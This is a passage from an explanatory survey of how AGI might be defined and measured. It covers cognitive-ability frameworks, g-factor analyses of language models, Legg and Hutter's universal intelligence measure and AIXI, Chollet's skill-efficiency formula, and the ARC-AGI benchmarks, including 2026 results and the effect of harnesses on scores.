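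Fourati's external evidence is weak. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% it scored on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a different reasoning benchmark. But a percentage means something different on each test, so two near matches could easily be coincidence.

The choice of average does not affect the definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, and a system can reach 100% on any of these averages only with full marks in every area. The choice matters when people use the score to judge how much progress remains, since they would see GPT-5 very differently with a score of 57%, 24% or zero.

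### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* does not combine its results into a single score. Its list of abilities draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, as well as correlations between test scores. The list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues include many of the same abilities but spread social ability over several domains. DeepMind does not treat speed as a separate faculty, partly because it depends on hardware.

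Researchers would first test a system on private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report the percentage of these people the system outperformed on each faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues give no comparable results for people. They describe a score of 100% as mastery of everything tested, a level that many secondary-school graduates would presumably not reach.

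DeepMind gives no pass mark for AGI, but it holds that a system that falls behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. One of its example profiles describes a system that scores above the median person on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the ten were normally distributed and correlated at 0.5, close to the usual figure for mental tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all of them. Such a system would have a more even profile than most of the people it was compared with.

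All the published profiles are hypothetical because many of the tests do not exist yet. The largest gaps in testing are in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026, it also launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

Even with good tests, researchers would have to decide what counts as part of the system. DeepMind recommends testing a model together with its built-in tools, since that is what people use. But if the system can search the web, a question about history no longer tests its memory. It also seems odd to call a model more intelligent because someone improved the software around it, just as we wouldn't call a person more intelligent for having a calculator. DeepMind leaves the details to be decided for each test.

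### Whether language models have a g factor

Both frameworks take their lists of abilities from research on people. Factor analysis can show whether machines' abilities are organised in a similar way. Ilić and Gignac applied it to language models, treating each model as a test-taker. In March 2024 they collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share their models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and Krakauer reports that a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. Models with more adjustable weights generally scored higher, though the benefit shrank as the models grew.

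Krakauer's own data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores, about twice as much as g does in people.

This does not mean that language models have more general intelligence than people. If a psychologist tested vocabulary, arithmetic and memory in children aged four to sixteen, the scores would correlate very strongly, mainly because older children do better at everything. Krakauer's sample has the same problem, since newer models beat older ones on almost every test. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the component's share fell to 77%, which is still high.

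Differences in training remain even after removing the effect of release date, because two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and in the amount of data their developers used. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text and that companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Either a general ability to solve problems or more training on everything would make scores rise together. A better test would compare models with equal amounts of training to see whether those that are better at mathematics are also better at unrelated tasks.

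Krakauer also suggests that the common factor has weakened as models have specialised. On a set of four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained for long reasoning appeared. But the second group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Krakauer then subtracts the common component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities, but most of that average comes from the method. Subtracting the common part of five almost equally weighted scores leaves remainders that must add up to about zero, which forces their average correlation close to −0.25. More interestingly, competition mathematics and advanced science remain positively correlated after the subtraction,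 as do school arithmetic and programming.

Factor analysis also cannot detect a weakness that every model shares. If all 591 models scored zero on long-term memory storage, their scores would not vary and so could not correlate with scores on any other test. A group of models could therefore have a very strong general factor even if they all lacked an ability that people use all day.

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, suggest using "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations, as psychologists do with general intelligence in people. By that standard, even the small and often weak models of early 2024 showed AGI, which is far from what most people mean by the term. Their distinction between intelligence and achievement is more useful. They define intelligence as the capacity to reach new goals, and they expect current ways of training and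 testing AI to produce achievement or expertise instead. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, so they call it "artificial general ability". Deciding between the two would require tests of how quickly a system learns something new.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine

A test of mental ability is useful because its results provide evidence about abilities it does not directly measure. Psychologists ask people to repeat strings of numbers because the task shows how much someone can hold in mind at once. A language model may complete the task by copying the numbers from its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full marks for working memory with text, but these marks may reveal little about whatever in a machine corresponds to working memory in people. Melanie Mitchell's doubts about models that pass the bar exam also apply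 to this kind of test.

The factor analyses partly support this objection. Ilić and Gignac chose their tests to represent four separate CHC abilities, but two of these, specialised knowledge and reading and writing, merged into a single factor. They also had to match tests to abilities largely by judgement. For example, they classified a test that involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene as fluid reasoning, though a model that had read many similar scenes might answer from memory.

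Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that intelligence tests are snapshots of a culture's values and conditions. Many teenagers now pass calculus, which was out of reach for almost everyone a few centuries ago, but Lupyan doesn't think they are more intelligent than their ancestors. If he is right, the abilities of "a well-educated adult" depend partly on what schools teach, and the standard for AGI will change with the curriculum.

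Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they test many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for a strength in one to hide a weakness in another. They also advise graders to reword questions, in case the originals were in a model's training data. Rewording would expose a memorised answer, but it would not help with the number-repeating task, which a model can do without having memorised anything.

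DeepMind's researchers think some human faculties will probably turn out not to matter for machines. They propose testing each faculty with several kinds of task so that no single format decides the result. They also say that researchers still need to show how scores on the faculties relate to performance in the real world. Psychologists established this link for human tests by comparing people's scores with their later results at school and work. For machines, researchers could check whether scores for planning or memory predict success on projects like those in the Remote Labor Index. Until they do, a system's profile of scores is better evidence of what it lacks than of what it can do.

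A list of human faculties also leaves out abilities that people lack. DeepMind gives the example of perceiving surroundings by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and expects future versions of its list to accommodate such abilities.

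## A mathematical measure with no human in it

A definition that doesn't mention people would cover abilities such as lidar perception without needing a longer list. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, worked one out with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body. They thought IQ tests could not provide one, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. A computer might also earn a respectable IQ score by using separate programs, each written for one type of question, and be useless at everything else.

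### Goals, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. Most described someone pursuing a goal in surroundings they do not fully know, who therefore has to learn. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities a system has, including any that people lack, and their definition does not list specific ones such as memory or planning.

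An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing keys. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as dog trainers use treats, because they cannot assume that every agent understands instructions. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but an environment can reward anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

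One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best player always guesses one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

Which of two agents does better can also depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to pick a time scale, so they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How much early success counts then depends on how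 each environment distributes its rewards over time.

They include every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, even if it is partly random. They defend this limit by pointing out that every known law of physics can be computed.

### Weighting by simplicity

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next number is 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct because "add two" is the simpler rule. If simple environments count most, agents that favour simple explanations will do better on average. The no-free-lunch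 theorems do not apply to this measure because they concern averages that weight all problems equally.

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero over and over. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. An environment's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so its weight is 2^(−K). The formula for an agent's intelligence is:

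Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. Σ adds up the results for all the environments. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score, Υ, lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue earns high rewards at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. It therefore ranks below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after each observation. A program that tracks the last two steps ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still.

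Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank on their scale. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and they accept that some learning algorithms might score higher than a person. This makes the scale hard to use for deciding whether a machine is an AGI, because it has no pass mark and the most obvious candidate, a typical person's score, is unknown.

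The weights are also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. This objection is fair, because success in simple environments does not matter more just because it may be wise to guess that an unfamiliar environment is simple. Most people would care more about how a machine performed in a hospital, which is a very complicated environment, than in the game with two coins.

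### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with all computable environments and treats each one's weight as the initial probability that it is the real one. After each observation, AIXI discards the environments that could not have produced what it has seen, and adjusts the probabilities of the rest according to how well they predicted it. If there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. If the first observation then ruled out the simplest environment and the other two had predicted it equally well, their probabilities would become 80% and 20%. AIXI then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

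No computer can run AIXI. Finding an environment's complexity means finding its shortest program, which requires checking what all the shorter programs produce. Some of them never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these in advance. Even if someone supplied the complexities, there would be far too many futures to consider. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ possible futures over 20 steps.

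*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an ordinary program could still come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. The program would contain a huge table of AIXI's responses to every possible history up to a length beyond which rewards hardly matter. The table exists mathematically, but nobody has a way to work out its entries. Legg and Hutter would count such a program as highly intelligent despite its absurd size, because they judge an agent only by its results. They argue that a rat with human problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

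### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. One language might have a built-in command for something that takes a page of code in another. In the theory, an idealised computer called the reference machine serves as the language. The table shows three environments whose complexities differ between two languages, along with the rewards two agents earn in each.

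| Environment | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward | Complexity and weight in the first language | Complexity and weight in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 2 bits, 1/4 |

In the first language, the specialist scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. The all-rounder scores 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/32, or about 0.219, so the specialist ranks as more intelligent. In the second language, the specialist scores only 1/32, or about 0.031, while the all-rounder scores 0.5 × 1/32 + 0.5 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/4, or about 0.328, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

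A program in one language will run in another if a translator comes with it, so a change of language can raise a complexity by at most the length of the translator. This limit is reassuring for predicting a sequence, because the change adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence. It is less reassuring for comparing agents. No complexity in the table changes by more than three bits, but that is enough to change a weight by a factor of eight, and a translator of 100 bits would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

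Leike and Hutter show how badly AIXI can behave with the wrong reference machine. Their argument uses any simple rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. A reference machine can give this environment a very short program and therefore a very large weight. If AIXI uses that machine, it will do nothing for as long as it expects to earn more than some tiny amount that way. It will never discover that the penalty doesn't exist in its real environment, because it would have to act to find out. Leike and Hutter call such a set of initial weights a "dogmatic prior". With the wrong prior, AIXI could correctly predict only every third digit of a binary sequence for its entire lifetime, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

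The same trick works on the measure itself. For any rule that a computer can follow, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score, so doing nothing can score as nearly the most intelligent behaviour. On another machine, AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to one. Leike and Hutter, one of whom helped to invent the measure, conclude that it is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a set of initial weights that stops AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from taking any action.

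Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. A ranking based only on such across-the-board superiority would not depend on the weights, but it could never place one agent above another.

Legg and Hutter had noticed the dependence on the reference machine in 2007. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected that switching between them would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. This is plausible, since Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived to produce bad results. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt was based on the length of the program each machine needs to imitate the others, but the calculation had no stable solution.

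Another suggestion is to require short translators in both directions between any new machine and a standard one. This leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it would give only weak protection against a simple dogma. If the rigged machine makes AIXI follow the rule whenever it expects to earn more than 0.001, programs for the standard machine need only about ten extra bits to run on the rigged one. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the rule, but the description of "do nothing" is very short.

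Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Such an agent sometimes tests a threat instead of obeying it forever. But Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent would take actions it knows are very likely to be expensive or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't fix the measure of intelligence, because the agent's behavior doesn't change the weights that determine the score.

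### A version people could use

Since nobody can compute the exact score, a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, testing an agent in each one and weighting the results by complexity. They also suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the number of steps a program runs to the program's length. A 20-bit program that runs for about 1,000 steps has a complexity of 30, and a 15-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a complexity of 35. Levin complexity is computable because a search can abandon any program that has run too long.

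José Hernández-Orallo had used this idea in the C-test, which resembles part of an IQ test. One question asks for the next letter in the sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between one series that runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and another that moves forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, so changing the reference machine is less likely to change the right answer. Legg and Hutter praised the test but objected that a person taking it only observes patterns and never has to act.

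In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a practical test from the formula. Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed their own interactive version, the anytime intelligence test, a year earlier. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the test places an agent in a series of automatically generated environments and allows for agents of very different ability and speed. "Anytime" means that the examiner can stop at any moment and still have a result. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), a student project on software for the test, describes the aim as a quick estimate of the subject's level that becomes more accurate as the test continues. The same test should work for apes, people and machines.

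*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) used an early version of such a test to compare AI algorithms with people, with discouraging results. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, though this did not show that a universal test was impossible. It explains that a universal test must keep the task the same for every subject while adapting the interface to each one, so an ape might press coloured buttons where a program receives numbers. Adapting the interface fairly is hard, because a poor result could mean that the subject is unintelligent or that the interface does not suit it.

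### AGI relative to a set of tasks

The choice of reference machine determines how much each environment counts. A definition based on jobs or mental abilities involves a similar choice about tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes that choice part of the definition. It defines a system as an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution of how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for resources such as computing time and memory.

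Given these, the system has to meet nine conditions. The first is breadth, which means reaching a certain score on all but a small share (for example, 5%) of the tasks. The system must also learn new tasks quickly, benefit from experience, combine its skills, cope with small changes to a task, pursue goals by itself, gain from using tools, judge its chances of success accurately and respect constraints.

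Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. For example, a system could qualify under a distribution containing only a task it does well, but not under one containing only a task it does badly. The theorem is true, but it follows almost immediately from including a distribution in the definition, and it does not prove that every sound definition needs one.

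A later theorem suggests a way to define general intelligence without choosing a distribution over tasks. Majumdar shows that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average score over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. A system that reaches the pass mark on every task will therefore reach it under every distribution, although Majumdar takes the theorem to rule out a definition that works for all distributions. Hendrycks and colleagues set a similar standard by requiring full marks in all ten domains. Under such a strict standard, however, one badly designed task could prevent any system from passing.

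Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the limit is 5% and a system fails on 1% of tasks. A change that moves less than four percentage points of probability from some tasks to others cannot push its failures above the limit. So only a system close to the limit is fragile. The theorem against universal robustness has a similar flaw. According to Majumdar, a system fails the robustness condition if a small change to the tasks makes its performance noticeably worse on any share of them, however small. That would be true only if the condition allowed no exceptions, but it allows some.

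Majumdar's boldest claim is that no computer program can reliably certify AGI, including one inside the AGI itself. The claim is based on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. As with AIXI, the difficulty is that some programs never finish.

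But Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a fixed budget. If the budget limits running time, every test run ends. With a finite list of tasks, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on all of them, as many times as its random choices required, and calculate the result. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. Even without a budget, the theorem would rule out only a method that works for every program. Programmers often prove things about particular programs, so an AI system might prove something about a particular successor. Majumdar's conclusion that self-improvement based on such checks is "ill-posed" therefore doesn't follow.

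Majumdar's stronger argument is that people who claim AGI should specify the tasks and the scoring. The AGI Society points out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named no definition or test when they said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Once the tasks and scoring are specified, evaluators can use ordinary statistics to check whether a system meets a condition such as breadth. If a system passes all 59 tasks drawn at random, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 5% of tasks drawn in the same way.

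## AGI as efficiency in learning new skills

A system might pass all 59 of those tasks only because its developers had trained it on thousands like them. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to address this problem. He argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they want at a task they know in advance, by writing their own knowledge into the program or supplying more training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks that are new to it.

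### Bought skill

One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. After training on 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players at a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

In the extreme case, a program could store an enormous number of game situations with a good move for each, then play by looking up the closest match. With enough data it could play almost any video game well, but none of that skill would help it with a game it had no data on.

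Playing chess well is a reasonable sign of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other tasks. But Deep Blue's engineers built the ability to play chess into it, so its victories are better evidence of their intelligence than of the machine's.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for every possible agent. He thinks human intelligence is broad but specialised, much as human bodies can climb mountains and swim but cannot survive on Venus. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple program at finding the longest route. He therefore measures intelligence over a chosen set of tasks, and for AGI he chooses tasks that people can learn.

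### The formula

For each task, Chollet multiplies skill by the difficulty of generalising from the training examples, then divides by prior knowledge plus experience. The formula for a system's intelligence is:

I = Avg [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Avg averages over the tasks. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value people place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of training situations and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. Σ sums over only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a learner that sometimes fails gets a lower score.

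The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- P, for priors, is the share of that program already present in the system before training.
- E, for experience, is the useful information the system receives during training and has not yet absorbed, added up over every step.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

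Generalization difficulty (GD) is zero if the simplest solution to the training examples also works in the test. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if the correct label for −0.1 in the test is "true". A program that remembered both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest explanation of the past can be poor preparation for the future, which is a warning against relying too heavily on Occam's razor.

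Suppose two learners reach the same final skill. The shortest good program for the task is 1,000 bits long, and both learners start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Each of ten lessons supplies another 50 bits, which leaves 300 for the learners to work out themselves, so GD is 0.3. The course repeats the ten lessons ten times.

The fast learner absorbs everything the first time, so repeats contain nothing new to it. Its experience is therefore 500 bits, and E is 0.5. The slow learner absorbs only 5 bits of each lesson per round, so it encounters 50 unabsorbed bits of a lesson in the first round, 45 in the second, and so on down to 5 in the tenth. That makes 275 bits per lesson and 2,750 across all lessons, so E is 2.75.

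If ω, θ and the probability of success are all 1, the fast learner scores 0.3 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.43, and the slow learner scores 0.3 ÷ (0.2 + 2.75), or about 0.10. The fast learner needed a tenth of the practice but scores only about four times as high, because the slow learner's later lessons contained less that was new to it and both learners started with some knowledge. A third system would have the same skill if its developer had written the whole program into it, but it would score zero because GD would be zero.

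Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because the formula, like Legg and Hutter's measure, relies on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet offered it as a guide for research, not as the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The doubt is reasonable, since a hospital hiring a surgeon cares much more about how well she operates than about how few operations it took her to learn.

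### The grid puzzles

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was a set of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a diagonal line until it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right within three attempts. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them individually.

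To keep prior knowledge equal, the puzzles assume only what some developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of ideas that people seem to have from birth. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small quantities can be counted and compared, along with basic geometry such as inside and outside. The puzzles avoid words and learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet admitted that psychologists had not settled the exact list.

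ARC-AGI-2, introduced in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with several steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second. The foundation tested the second version on more than 400 untrained people, whereas Chollet had checked only that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each puzzle in the first.

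Chollet listed several weaknesses of his puzzle test in 2019. He had not measured how much generalisation any puzzle required, or shown that a high score predicted success at anything else. He also suggested a more direct test, in which test-takers would interact with a task and be scored on how much feedback they needed to master it.

### The games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is close to that suggestion. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

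The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent exploring. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats this as a measure of learning efficiency, since each action gives the player more experience of the game. A level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions, so a system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. A system that needed twice as many actions as people on every level would score 25%, while one that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%.

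The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the benchmark, sets the human baseline for each level at roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. At launch, the foundation had instead based it on the second-best player out of ten, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

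ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if just two of its ten testers completed every level. A typical person would therefore not complete them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A machine that scores 100% has done much better than an ordinary player, partly because the baseline for each level excludes people who failed it.

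### How quickly the scores rose

The table gives the main results, with ARC-AGI-3's launch score from the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
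| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |

AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version. Its 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and later entries mostly did the same. Language models that answered immediately did badly regardless of size. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the second version, the top score passed 90% about sixteen months after the test was introduced. The winner of its 2025 competition scored 24% using a model with only 4 billion weights, so the rise to 90.4% partly reflects the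 use of much larger models.

Models improved even faster on the third version. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists intermediate scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already scored over 90% on both older versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 then nearly quadrupled Sol's record. Astra more than doubled Opus 5's score on 3 September, less than six months after that version's release.

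### Whether a model may keep its thoughts

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It argued that a general system should not need a harness someone had designed for the test. In one experiment that supported this view, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders make a different complaint, that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Bigio and Sanders let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, which OpenAI calls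 "compaction". Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the private games, which are harder. In a reply included in the article, Chollet still ruled out any harness made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

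ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in two ways. Its standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons before each move, including these four:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
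|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did well at every reasoning setting with the adapter, but with the standard harness it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

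According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how different companies' models compare under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol earned its 7.8% on the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness.

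The adapter allows a better comparison with people than the standard harness does, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next. A person who had to rely on a few written notes would also play badly. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage even with the standard harness, but it did not require the same of people. The adapter also contains no advice about the games, so its result is much better evidence of general ability than a score from a harness that includes hand-written strategies or lets the model write and run programs, which the human testers could not do.

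### Learning or preparation

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. The best entries in a 2025 preview competition tried as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%. Astra instead appeared to work out how each game worked. It wrote compact notes on the position of objects, the rules and its plans, in a shorthand it made up for each game.

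Even if a model has never seen the games in a private test, it may have practised extensively on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can happen. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions, until it has practised on millions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the grid puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

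For the third version, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones. This stops models from succeeding by memorising particular games, but they can still practise on similar ones. Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, suggest that its improvement was narrower than its ARC score implies. The Decoder reports that it only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

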